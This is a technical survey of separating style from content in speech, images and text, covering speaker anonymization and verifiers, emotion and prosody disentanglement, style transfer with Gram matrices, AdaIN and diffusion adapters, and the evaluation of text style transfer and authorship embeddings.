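Torres and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the information in each code, because a generator may fail to use something that the code contains. Tripling the generator's size barely changed the equal error rates, which suggests that its size was not the problem. For a code with 1,024 clusters, they measured an equal error rate of 32.4 percent, which suggests that much of the information about the speaker had been lost. But Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier directly on counts of HuBERT clusters, without generating any speech, and with a similar code of 1,000 clusters it picked the right speaker from a fixed list 96 percent of the time. The two studies used different recordings and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone with access to the code may learn more about the speaker than someone who only hears the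 output.

The measured error rate also depends on the verifier. Torres and colleagues used a public one trained on ordinary speech. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, converted telephone conversations into other voices and tested two versions of a verifier on them, with five utterances on each side of every comparison. The version trained on ordinary speech had an equal error rate of 43.8 percent. After further training on converted speech, the rate fell to 18.7 percent. The converted recordings still contained much information about the speaker that the first version had not been trained to detect. For this reason, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition for systems that conceal a speaker's identity, uses a verifier trained on anonymised speech. It also measures word errors and emotion recognition.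 The 48.4 percent is not proof of anonymity unless a verifier trained on the generator's own output produces a similar figure.

Even a perfect content code would not conceal every speaker, because people differ in vocabulary and sentence structure. Garg and colleagues also gave a system only the transcripts of converted speech, and its equal error rate in recognizing speakers was 39.6 percent with five utterances and 28.2 percent with fifteen. The separation still worked as intended, since the words were supposed to stay the same. A whistle-blower who wants to stay anonymous would have to change the words too.

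### Separating emotion from timbre

To make a chatbot sound warmer, a developer needs to change the emotion in its speech without changing the voice. A bottleneck that isolates the words doesn't help, because it separates emotion and timbre from the words but not from each other.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Text-To-Speech Based on Mutual-Information-Guided Emotion-Timbre Disentanglement*, extract two codes from a reference recording, one for timbre and one for emotion, and penalise the information they share. Mutual information is zero when knowing one code says nothing about the other. Computing it exactly is impractical, so they train a small network $T$ to score pairs of codes, and use the inequality

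$$I(Y,Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the emotion code and $Z$ the timbre code. Matched pairs take both codes from the same recording, and shuffled pairs combine codes from different recordings. If a certain timbre tends to occur with anger, $T$ can learn to give matched pairs higher scores, which raises the right-hand side. If the codes are independent, matched and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the right-hand side cannot exceed zero. Training alternates between updating $T$ to raise the right-hand side and updating the extractors to lower it. Because the right-hand side is only a lower bound, it can be low even when the codes are related, if $T$ has not learned the relationship.

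The penalty does not determine which code holds the emotion, so Yang and colleagues also train one classifier to predict the emotion from the emotion code and another to predict the speaker from the timbre code. These classifiers mattered more than the penalty. An emotion recogniser averaged 82.4 percent accuracy on speech generated by the full system, 76.4 percent without the penalty, and 56.8 percent without the classifiers. The experiment covered five emotions and only ten English speakers.

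Prosody raises a similar problem, because a speaker's usual pitch helps to identify them. Everson and Ostendorf trained an encoder for prosody and found that a classifier could identify the speaker from its output 41 percent of the time. They tried subtracting each speaker's average pitch from the features the encoder learns to predict, but this made no difference on its own (42 percent). They also tried an adversarial penalty, which trains the encoder to produce output from which a classifier, trained at the same time, cannot identify the speaker. The penalty alone lowered the figure to 22 percent but made the encoder worse at marking where phrases end. Using both lowered it to 14 percent, and the encoder marked phrase endings as well as it had originally. Presumably the penalty alone had conflicted with the training targets, which still contained the speaker's average pitch.

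Adversarial penalties do not always remove the speaker's identity from the content code effectively. Qian and colleagues compared AutoVC with an earlier voice conversion system that used such a penalty. On the same 20 speakers, a classifier identified the speaker from the content code 45.1 percent of the time for the earlier system and 14.2 percent of the time for AutoVC.

### Pitch and accent

In Torres and colleagues' experiment, no code brought the pitch correlation down to zero. To see what the correlation leaves out, take the squared difference between the original and generated pitch curves, averaged over the recording. It splits into three parts:

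$$(\mu_o-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_o-\sigma_g)^2 + 2\,\sigma_o\sigma_g\,(1-\rho).$$

The first part compares the average pitch ($\mu$) of the original and generated voices, the second compares how widely their pitch ranges ($\sigma$), and the third depends on how closely the two pitch curves rise and fall together ($\rho$, the correlation). With the 64-entry transcript-trained code, the average pitch was typically off by about five semitones, so the speaker's register was largely lost. The correlation was still 0.34, and the lowest for any code was 0.26.

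Words constrain intonation. "Are you in pain?" tends to rise at the end no matter who asks it, so a generator given only the words can predict part of the pitch curve. A correlation of about 0.3 is therefore roughly what remains when a code holds almost no pitch information of its own, and it should not be counted as leakage.

Words only partly determine intonation, and the rest can carry meaning. "You took twelve grams" is a statement if the pitch falls and a question if it rises. A chatbot that received only a code for the words could not distinguish a worried relative reporting an overdose from one asking about it. Quamer and colleagues warn that aggressive bottlenecks also suppress accent and emotional tone. This loss may be acceptable for a call centre that wants to hide its staff's identity, but probably not for an emergency line.

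Accent poses a different problem because it consists partly of the speech sounds themselves. A system that converts accents must change how the vowels and consonants sound while keeping the intended words the same. *PHONOS* (2026), which describes a system for converting accents in live speech, reports speaker-similarity scores for a comparable system. When that system rebuilt speech without changing the accent, the result scored 0.86 for similarity to the original speaker. With the same target voice but a converted accent, it scored 0.72. The paper suggests that speaker encoders respond to pronunciation as well as to timbre. Someone who saw only the scores might therefore mistake the intended change of accent for a change of voice.

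### Why speaker classifiers can mislead

A speaker classifier can be wrong about timbre in several ways. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tested seven widely used verifiers by dividing a speaker's recordings into two groups and treating one group as synthetic. Both groups contain the same voice, so the equal error rate should be at the chance level of 50 percent, and with a random division it was. When they separated short recordings from long ones, the rate fell to between 30 and 39 percent. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered it to between 15 and 38 percent. One verifier's rate fell to 1 percent after a change in tonal balance that people would not hear as a change of speaker.

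These tests follow the usual way of judging a voice clone, in which a verifier separates synthetic from genuine recordings of one person. In that setup, a score of 50 percent means a perfect copy, and differences in length or sound quality can make a good clone score badly. Torres and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to this problem because every pair includes a generated recording, whether or not the speakers match. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that verifiers capture little about rhythm, so a clone with the right timbre and the wrong rhythm could score well.

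Verifiers can also rely on sounds that people barely notice. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier only on frequencies between 20 and 24 kilohertz, which are above the range of human hearing, and it identified the right speaker out of 100 half the time. They then asked 45 listeners to rate the similarity of pairs of voices from 1 to 5. Full recordings averaged 4.44 when both were of the same person and 2.29 when they were of different people. When listeners heard only the frequencies above 8 kilohertz, recordings of the same person averaged 1.24. Speech filtered this way sounds unnatural, which may explain part of the low rating.

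Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, found that more accurate verifiers did not tend to agree better with listeners about how similar different speakers sound. They trained verifiers in 35 ways and compared the verifiers' scores with human ratings. The correlation between a verifier's equal error rate and its agreement with listeners was 0.07. Agreement depended instead on the training objective. For one model, a different objective raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.41 while the equal error rate stayed at 1.47 percent.

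One explanation for why speaker verifiers can disagree with listeners is that training a model to classify thousands of speakers encourages it to spread them over many independent directions, whereas people seem to judge voices by only a few. Consistent with this, restricting one verifier's output to three numbers raised its agreement with listeners from 0.08 to 0.74, although it became much worse at recognising speakers. The right test therefore depends on the use. Someone hiding from automatic identification needs to defeat the best verifier available, while a studio dubbing an actor needs to ask listeners.

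### When a model judges tone by the words

A spoken chatbot must also recognise its users' tone. If someone says "I'm fine" while sobbing, the words alone are misleading. Audio-language models, which take in speech and answer in text, typically have an audio encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced where information about tone gets lost between the audio and the answer. They used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered.

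A simple classifier could identify the style from the encoder's later layers 82 to 85 percent of the time. But when the researchers asked three small open models to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni's answers matched the style only 54 percent of the time, Chroma's 23 percent and Qwen2-Audio's 20 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. The scores are somewhat harsh, since Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which is wrong but shows that the slow, quiet delivery affected the answer.

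Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have nearly identical encoders. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between the models mainly to training. Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which requires information about delivery, while Qwen2-Audio learned to produce only text. They retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to keep style and suppress the words, but the model's answers depended on the words as much as before.

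To measure that dependence, they compared how much the predicted tone $\hat t$ shares with the text $x$ and with the true style $e$:

$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)+\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)}.$$

NMI is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A ratio near 1 means the answers follow the words, and a ratio near 0 means they follow the delivery. The ratio was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

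Koduru and colleagues state that the measure is biased towards the words, because there are many different sentences but only seven styles. They sorted the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary and calculated the ratios again. The order of the models stayed the same, but the values fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02, and Chroma moved from well above one half to well below it. The ratio can show that Qwen2-Audio depends more on the words than Qwen2.5-Omni does, but not whether Chroma's answers depend more on the words or on the delivery.

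## Images: separating the look of a picture from its subject

Speech engineers can train a code on transcripts, which record exactly what has to stay the same, but pictures have no equivalent. A caption that mentions a pill packet on a table probably won't describe the packet's angle or the shape of its shadow, and either could count as content or style. In 2015, three researchers in Tübingen found a usable separation of the two in VGG, a network that others had built to recognise objects in photographs.

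### Style as correlations between features

VGG consists of layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a table of how strongly it responds at each position in the picture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, rebuilt a picture from the feature maps of one layer at a time. Early layers gave back almost the exact pixels. Later layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels, so the researchers used a later layer to represent content. If $P_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in a photograph, and $F_{ik}$ is its response in a new picture, the content loss is

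$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik}-P_{ik})^2.$$

It is zero when every filter responds equally strongly in the same places.

For style, they compared the filters with one another. They multiplied the maps of filters $i$ and $j$ position by position and added up the products:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

The table of all these sums is the Gram matrix. The style loss compares the new picture's Gram matrix, $G$, with the painting's, $A$, in five layers:

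$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\sum_{l}\frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where layer $l$ has $N_l$ filters, $M_l$ positions and weight $w_l = 1/5$.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for curved strokes and one for yellow, and the picture has four positions, two at the top and two at the bottom. In a painting with a bright sky, the stroke filter responds with $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ and the yellow filter with $(1, 3, 0, 0)$. Then $G_{11} = 4 + 1 = 5$, $G_{22} = 1 + 9 = 10$ and $G_{12} = 2 + 3 = 5$, so

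$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

If everything moves to the bottom, the responses become $(0, 0, 2, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 3)$. The sums contain the same products in a different order, so the matrix doesn't change. If only the yellow moves, $G_{12}$ falls to zero. The matrix therefore records that yellow and curved strokes occur together, but not where.

However, each "position" corresponds to a patch of the picture, and the patches grow larger in later layers. A large patch can contain a whole star, so the Gram matrix can still record that the painting has stars, even though it discards where they are.

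To paint a photograph in the style of an artwork, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$. Usually no picture brings both losses to zero, so the user has to balance them by choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016), a fuller account of the method, reports that a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 1 to 10,000 produced the painting's texture with hardly any of the photograph, and a ratio of 1 to 10 produced the photograph with little of the style. Using an early layer for the content loss made the texture look laid over the photograph.

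### Style as scale and shift

This process could take up to an hour for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, made it nearly a thousand times faster by replacing the search with one operation on the feature maps, followed by a decoder that turns the result into a picture. For each filter, the operation gives the photograph's map $x$ the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's map $y$:

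$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

If a filter's responses to the photograph are $(1, 3, 1, 3)$, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1. If its responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, rescaling the photograph's responses to match gives $(8, 12, 8, 12)$. The high values stay in the same places, which preserves the layout, but the overall level now comes from the painting. If the filter detects a certain brushstroke, the output will contain about as much of it as the painting does.

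A mean and a standard deviation describe each filter separately. In the two-filter example, they would be the same whether the yellow was on the strokes or below them. Zhang and Tang (2025) note in their survey, *Style Transfer*, that the size of a Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of filters, while these statistics grow only in proportion to it. For 512 filters, there are 1,024 numbers instead of 131,328 distinct ones. Huang and Belongie got similar results when they trained with Gram matrices, so losing the information about which filters respond together apparently mattered little. This may be because later filters respond to combinations such as yellow strokes.

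Huang and Belongie also tested whether the mean and spread of each feature map carry style. Earlier networks, each limited to one style, had learned faster with instance normalisation, which resets these statistics for each picture. Most of this advantage disappeared when Huang and Belongie converted all the training pictures to one style beforehand. It remained when they gave the pictures the same contrast instead, which counts against the usual explanation that instance normalisation helps by removing differences in contrast.

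StyleGAN, a generator Nvidia researchers published in 2018, applies the same scaling and shifting at each of its layers, but computes the values from a random code instead of a painting. In its portraits, the early layers mostly control pose and the shape of the face, and the late layers mostly control colour and fine detail. "Style" in StyleGAN therefore includes pose, which Timilsina and colleagues counted as content in their animal pictures.

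### Why objects leak from the reference

With a diffusion model, a user can describe the subject in words and supply a reference picture for the style. Content leakage occurs when objects from the reference picture also appear in the output. Suppose the developer of the health chatbot asks for "a pill packet" and supplies a watercolour still life that includes a glass of wine. If the glass appears next to the packet, the illustration suggests taking paracetamol with alcohol.

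Many systems use an add-on called IP-Adapter to read the reference. It encodes the picture with CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned to give a picture and its caption similar representations. A second attention operation then runs beside the one that reads the text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, write the combination as

$$Z=\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K_{\text{text}},V_{\text{text}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K_{\text{ref}},V_{\text{ref}}).$$

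Here $Q$ comes from the unfinished picture, $K$ and $V$ come from the text or the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reference. Captions usually name objects, so a CLIP representation of the still life is likely to include the wine glass, and nothing in the formula removes it.

*Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (Dong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt is "a girl", the reference picture contains a hat, and the generated girl wears a hat. Dong and colleagues suggest that the reference overrides the text because a picture carries more information than a short prompt and is easier for the model to reproduce. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces this leakage but also weakens the style. When they raised it from 0.2 to 0.4, leakage increased, yet some pictures at the lower settings had hardly any of the intended style.

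### Controlling where the reference enters

The denoiser processes a picture in a series of blocks, some at coarse resolution and some at fine. InstantStyle, a method from 2024, feeds the reference into selected blocks only. Dong and colleagues found that the reference affected layout and objects mainly through the deep, coarse blocks, and texture and detail through the shallow ones. They also found that it influenced layout and colour early in denoising, style mostly in the middle, and fine texture at the end.

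They therefore rebalanced attention between the text and the reference by varying $\lambda$ by block and stage. The block weights are 0.1 for deep blocks, 0.4 for intermediate ones and 0.7 for shallow ones, and the stage weights rise from 0.9 to 5.0. Multiplying the two gives the reference a weight of 0.09 in a deep block at the start, when the text can determine the layout, and 3.5 in a shallow block at the end.

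Dong and colleagues also steer the picture away from unwanted objects in the reference image. A diffusion model normally makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. The researchers mix a description of the reference's content into the second prediction, at a weight of 0.3. If that description includes "wine glass", exaggerating the difference pushes the picture away from wine glasses.

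In a user study, people chose the best three of six pictures, and this method received 29.2 percent of the preferences, compared with 10.7 percent for InstantStyle and 8.4 percent for plain IP-Adapter. The other three competitors ran on a different base model, so only these two are directly comparable. The separation between blocks is imperfect. When the reference entered only through shallow blocks, the pictures followed the text well but lost much of their similarity to the reference.

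### Removing content from the reference's features

Other methods edit the reference's representation before it reaches the denoiser. A small example shows how they differ. Let the still life have the representation $f=(3,1)$ and "wine glass" have $c=(1,1)$. Their similarity, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, is $3+1=4$.

InstantStyle subtracts the text's representation from the picture's. This gives $(2,0)$, whose similarity to the wine glass is 2. Subtraction assumes that CLIP represents a painted wine glass and the words "wine glass" in nearly the same way. Zhu and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails for complex references, and that subtraction then damages the style. It is also unclear how much to subtract.

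Zhu and colleagues instead set some entries to zero. They sort the products, here 3 and 1, into clusters and remove the entries in the highest cluster, which gives $(0,1)$, with a similarity of 1. They tested this with references showing 10 kinds of object in 21 styles. CLIP recognised the requested object, rather than the reference's, in 97.2 percent of the pictures, compared with 82.0 percent for InstantStyle. InstantStyle had a slightly higher style score, 0.290 against 0.273, but people chose the masked version far more often. Using two clusters instead of five removes more entries. On 3D-model styles, this improved the match to the text from 0.188 to 0.213 but reduced the match to the reference from 0.487 to 0.474.

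A projection removes exactly the part of $f$ that points along $c$. In the example, that part is $\frac{4}{2}c=(2,2)$, which leaves $(1,-1)$ with a similarity of zero. Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for many directions at once. They took 350 subjects and rendered each in 10 of 100 styles, then modelled the CLIP representation of each picture as

$$z=\mu+a_{\text{content}}+b_{\text{style}}+\varepsilon,$$

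where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms do not explain. The term $a$ for a teapot is, roughly, what teapots in all styles have in common. The 128 main directions among these content terms form the content subspace. After removing those directions from the style terms, the researchers kept the 8 main ones that remained as the style subspace. TRACE then removes part of the reference's content and, in the same way, part of the original style of the picture that the user wants to restyle. As with any such method, the examples decide which directions count as style.

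The cleaning worked well on the representations themselves. For a given picture, the researchers looked up the ten others with the most similar representations. Before cleaning, about 41 percent of these showed the same subject and 9 percent had the same style. Afterwards, 9 percent showed the same subject and 21 percent had the same style. Style had become a larger part of what remained, but these figures don't measure how much of the original style survived.

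### The trade-off between leakage and style

Le and colleagues answered that by changing how much of the content component they removed and keeping everything else the same. They measured style with CSD, an encoder trained to compare styles. For leakage, they used DINO, an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures, and converted the pictures to greyscale to reduce the effect of colour. If $f_c$, $f_s$ and $f_g$ are the DINO representations of the original picture, the style reference and the output, leakage is

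$$\frac{(f_g-f_c)\cdot(f_s-f_c)}{\lVert f_s-f_c\rVert^2}.$$

The table shows how far the output has moved from the original toward the reference, as a percentage of the distance between them.

| Share of content component removed | Style similarity | Style correctly identified | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 90.8% | 34.1 |
| 60 percent | 34.9 | 69.7% | 21.6 |
| All | 26.8 | 56.4% | 17.6 |

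Removing 60 percent of the component reduced leakage by 37 percent and style similarity by 34 percent. Removing the rest reduced leakage by a further 18 percent and style similarity by a further 23 percent. Because the cleaning reduced style similarity about as much as leakage, the researchers chose 60 percent as a compromise.

Some of the lost "style" may have been content, though. A leaked wine glass makes the output look more like the reference, which could raise a style score as well as a leakage score. Le and colleagues ran a smaller test with four styles, each represented by three references with different subjects. Cleaning lowered style similarity from 62.8 to 46.3, but the share of outputs whose style was correctly identified fell only from 66.3 to 63.3 percent. The same change can even count as better style transfer in one study and as leakage in another. Dong and colleagues measured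 style by similarity in DINO representations, whereas in TRACE a move towards the reference in DINO representations counts as leakage.

In *CLeaR*, Zhou and Chen (2026) call the problem the leakage-degradation dilemma and propose a solution. A language model describes the content of the reference, and an image generator draws that description as an ordinary picture. Their method then projects the content picture's representation out of the reference's. Because both representations come from pictures, this avoids the mismatch between words and images in InstantStyle. The method repeats the projection in five encoders, because each captures different aspects of style and content. It then starts from noise and searches for a single picture that matches all five cleaned representations. For a painting of a tree, hills and a church steeple under a starry sky, the new picture kept the starry brushstrokes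 and lost most of the rest. The new picture replaces the reference in IP-Adapter, and corrections during the last tenth of the denoising keep the output close to the cleaned style.

Zhou and Chen compared CLeaR with eight other systems on all 2,920 combinations of 73 styles and 40 prompts. The table shows five of the nine systems. The first leakage column gives DINO similarity to the reference's content. The rating comes from a language model, with 5 meaning the least leakage. The last two columns use SigLIP, an encoder that CLeaR does not use to generate pictures.

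| System | Style (CSD) | Leakage (DINO) | Leakage rating | Style (SigLIP) | Leakage (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Distillation | 0.630 | 0.322 | 1.84 | 0.669 | 0.588 |
| InstantStyle | 0.492 | 0.263 | 2.75 | 0.609 | 0.529 |
| Feature masking | 0.416 | 0.197 | 3.45 | 0.588 | 0.521 |
| StyleAligned | 0.206 | 0.177 | 3.85 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| CLeaR | 0.682 | 0.066 | 4.16 | 0.754 | 0.527 |

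In the first three columns, the four older systems fit the dilemma exactly, since each one that leaks less also has less style. The dilemma doesn't always hold, because a fifth system, StyleShot, beat InstantStyle on both. CLeaR appears to avoid it altogether, with the most style and the least leakage.

However, CLeaR adjusts its pictures to score well on CSD and DINO, the same encoders used to evaluate it. When SigLIP is used instead, CLeaR still leads in style, but feature masking does slightly better on leakage. With Nomic, another independent encoder, CLeaR is only slightly better than StyleAligned on leakage, at 0.748 against 0.751. Two language models that had no part in the method, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, did rate CLeaR best for leakage. They may detect small leaked objects that barely affect an encoder's overall similarity score. Zhou and Chen conclude that using the same encoders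 for adjustment and evaluation did not bias their results. The independent tests support this conclusion for style, but for leakage they support a smaller improvement than the 61 percent reduction measured with DINO.

Results also varied by style. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less leakage, Impressionism scored 0.92, Baroque 0.27 and Classicism 0.02. Zhou and Chen attribute the low scores to religious, mythological and historical paintings, which contain figures and symbols that are hard to list in a description. But Pointillism, which is defined by its dots of paint, scored only 0.14. The test used one reference picture for each style, so a low score may reflect the particular painting more than the style. In line art, stick figures and icons, the search sometimes failed completely and produced either an almost empty picture or a copy of the reference.

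### When the subject may belong to the style

Zhou and Chen used the painting with the tree and the steeple, evidently van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, to show how much the extracted style depends on the written description. When they deleted "tree" from the list of contents, the tree returned to the extracted style and the steeple stayed out. Deleting "church steeple" instead had the opposite result. The user can therefore choose what to treat as content, but the method provides no way to determine which choice is right.

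The tree in *The Starry Night* is a cypress, which van Gogh painted repeatedly. Gatys and colleagues thought style might include the composition of a scene and the choice of subject, as well as brushstrokes and colour. They also thought it impossible to paint in that painting's style without shapes that resemble its stars. Goodman would have agreed that what an artist depicts can be part of the style.

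A system given forty van Goghs instead of one could learn that cypresses recur, but so do olive trees, wheat fields and thick paint, and how often something recurs does not determine whether a user wants it. A tourist board that orders a poster of its harbour "in the style of van Gogh" would probably reject a cypress on the quay, while a museum that wants to imagine what van Gogh would have painted in the same town might welcome one. A leakage score would penalise both pictures for including the tree.

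## Text: rewriting in another style without changing the meaning

A program can change the brushwork throughout a picture of a harbour and leave the harbour recognisable, because the picture has so many pixels. A sentence may have only ten words, and many of them carry both style and meaning. In "The pharmacist was brilliant", "brilliant" makes the sentence informal and enthusiastic, and it is also the only word that gives the writer's opinion. To make the tone cooler, a system has to replace that word, but "competent" and "satisfactory" also change the opinion.

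Early systems sometimes replaced the wrong words. *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) gives the example of a system that turned the restaurant review "the menudo here is perfect" into "the terrible here is awkward" when it was supposed to make the review negative. The training signal came from a classifier that recognised negative text, and a negative word could raise the classifier's score even if it replaced "menudo", the name of a Mexican soup.

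### Removing style from a sentence code

At the time, most researchers tried to separate style from content inside the model. An encoder turned a sentence into a code, and a decoder rebuilt the sentence from that code and a style label, such as "positive". A user could then change the label. To keep style out of the code, researchers trained the encoder with an adversarial penalty, as some speech systems do. The penalty grew when a classifier, called the discriminator, could identify the style from the code.

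Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested whether these codes were free of style. They trained such a model with penalties of different strengths, then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the discriminator, on the finished codes. With no penalty, the discriminator identified the sentiment 89 percent of the time. With the strongest penalty, its accuracy was 52 percent, about as good as guessing, but the new classifier still identified the sentiment 85 percent of the time.

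The encoder had probably learned to produce codes that one particular classifier got wrong, and that classifier had to keep adjusting as the codes changed. As with the verifier that did poorly on converted voices until it was trained further, a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that the code can retain the old style as long as the decoder learns to overwrite it with the new one. They dropped the penalty and used back-translation, a technique from machine translation. Suppose the model turns the negative sentence "The queue was endless" into the positive "The queue was short". It is then trained to recover the original sentence when given "The queue was short" and asked for a negative version. If the first rewrite had left out the queue, the model could not recover it, so training favours rewrites that keep the subject. In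 their experiments, this model wrote better text than models that tried to separate style from content in the code.

*Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (2019) describes another system that left style and content mixed in its latent code. The system changed the code in small steps until a classifier detected the desired attribute. Steering a language model's activations works on a similar principle.

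### When the style is also the claim

Some rewrites by Subramanian and colleagues' model look odd as changes of style. To make a man's post sound like a woman's, the model turned "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking" into a remark about hair and a mermaid. To make an annoyed post relaxed, it replaced a speeding ticket with a haircut and a foot massage. The researchers define content as anything in the sentence that does not depend on the attribute being changed, so the beard and the speeding ticket may not count as content.

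Sentiment transfer has the same difficulty. Suppose a patient writes, "This tablet stopped my toothache within an hour." A negative version might be, "This tablet did nothing for my toothache." The patient now reports the opposite result. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) prompts a language model to rate how well such rewrites preserve content, with instructions to consider only the information conveyed and to ignore differences in sentiment. These instructions conflict in the tablet example because changing the sentiment also changes the information about whether the tablet worked.

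Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, therefore exclude sentiment from style transfer and require every rewrite to be a paraphrase. Two leading systems, one of them the back-translation model, often failed this requirement even when making sentences more or less formal, which can usually be done without changing the meaning. Human judges accepted fewer than 25 percent of these rewrites as paraphrases.

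The usual scoring method had hidden these failures. Researchers measured style accuracy, similarity of meaning and fluency separately, averaged each over all the test sentences and then combined the averages. To show the flaw in this method, Krishna and colleagues built a useless system that copied 40 percent of its inputs unchanged and answered the rest with random sentences in the target style. The copies scored well on meaning and the random sentences scored well on style, so the averages looked respectable even though hardly any sentence succeeded at both. Multiplying the three scores for each sentence before averaging gives such a system a low score.

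| System (formality test) | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Combined after averaging | Combined for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or pick at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Back-translation | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The last row is Krishna and colleagues' own method. One model paraphrases the sentence, which removes much of its original style. A second model then rewrites the paraphrase in the new style. To write like Shakespeare, for example, it is trained to turn paraphrases of Shakespeare back into the original text. The researchers trained the first model on paraphrases that share few words with the original, because a close paraphrase would keep too much of the old style.

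Style accuracy in these tests is measured by a classifier, which may itself rely on content. *Style or Content?* tested this by training classifiers to distinguish translations of the Bible, which express the same verses in different words. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) reports the results. When each translation was paired with its own passages in training, the classifier was 94.9 percent accurate on similar data, but only 55.3 percent accurate when the passages no longer indicated the translation, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier trained on data where the passages did not indicate the translation scored about 87 percent on both kinds of test data.

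### Measuring an author's style without the topic

Recent systems try to imitate a particular person, which is harder than changing how formal a text is. Suppose a clinic wants its chatbot's answers to read like emails from its pharmacist. No single label describes her style, so the usual measure is a style embedding, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts in similar styles. The clinic could use one to compare the chatbot's answers with her old emails.

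Many embeddings, including the widely used LUAR, are trained on texts labelled by author, with the aim of placing texts by the same person close together. In a small test in *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), LUAR ranked the right author first 83 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2. But people tend to return to the same topics, so if the pharmacist mostly writes about medicines, an embedding can identify her by topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) found that embeddings trained on authorship also respond to writing style, so a LUAR score mixes style and topic.

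In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) reduced the influence of topic by training on Reddit comments in which those by different authors came from the same conversation. Everyone in a conversation is discussing roughly the same thing, so topic is much less help in telling the authors apart.

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a test of whether an embedding gives style more weight than content. In one example, the original text is "u shouldnt take more than 4 grams a day". One alternative, "r u coming to the pharmacy later", has the same style but different content. The other, "You should not take more than 4 grams a day", has the same content in a more formal style. The embedding passes if it places the first alternative closer to the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. A general language model, RoBERTa, succeeded 5 percent of the time, an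 embedding trained on authorship without controlling for topic 24 percent, and the best embedding trained on conversations 42 percent, so even the last usually placed the text with the same content closer. The test is hard because the wrong answer shares most of its words with the original. An embedding could also pass without capturing style, by placing any texts with the same content far apart. For these reasons, the researchers recommend using the test alongside others.

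When researchers grouped comments using the best embedding, some of the groups depended on details that few readers would call style. In one group, 97 percent of comments had no final punctuation, and in another, 90 percent used a kind of apostrophe that was rare in the other groups. A high similarity score could therefore come partly from copying a writer's apostrophes.

People in the same conversation may still talk about different things, so Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, had GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases that differ in one of 40 style features, such as contractions or the passive voice. On a version of the same test that gives equal weight to five features, their embedding scored 0.29, against 0.22 for Wegmann and colleagues' embedding and 0.03 for LUAR. One of the 40 style features is positive sentiment, which Krishna and colleagues count as meaning.

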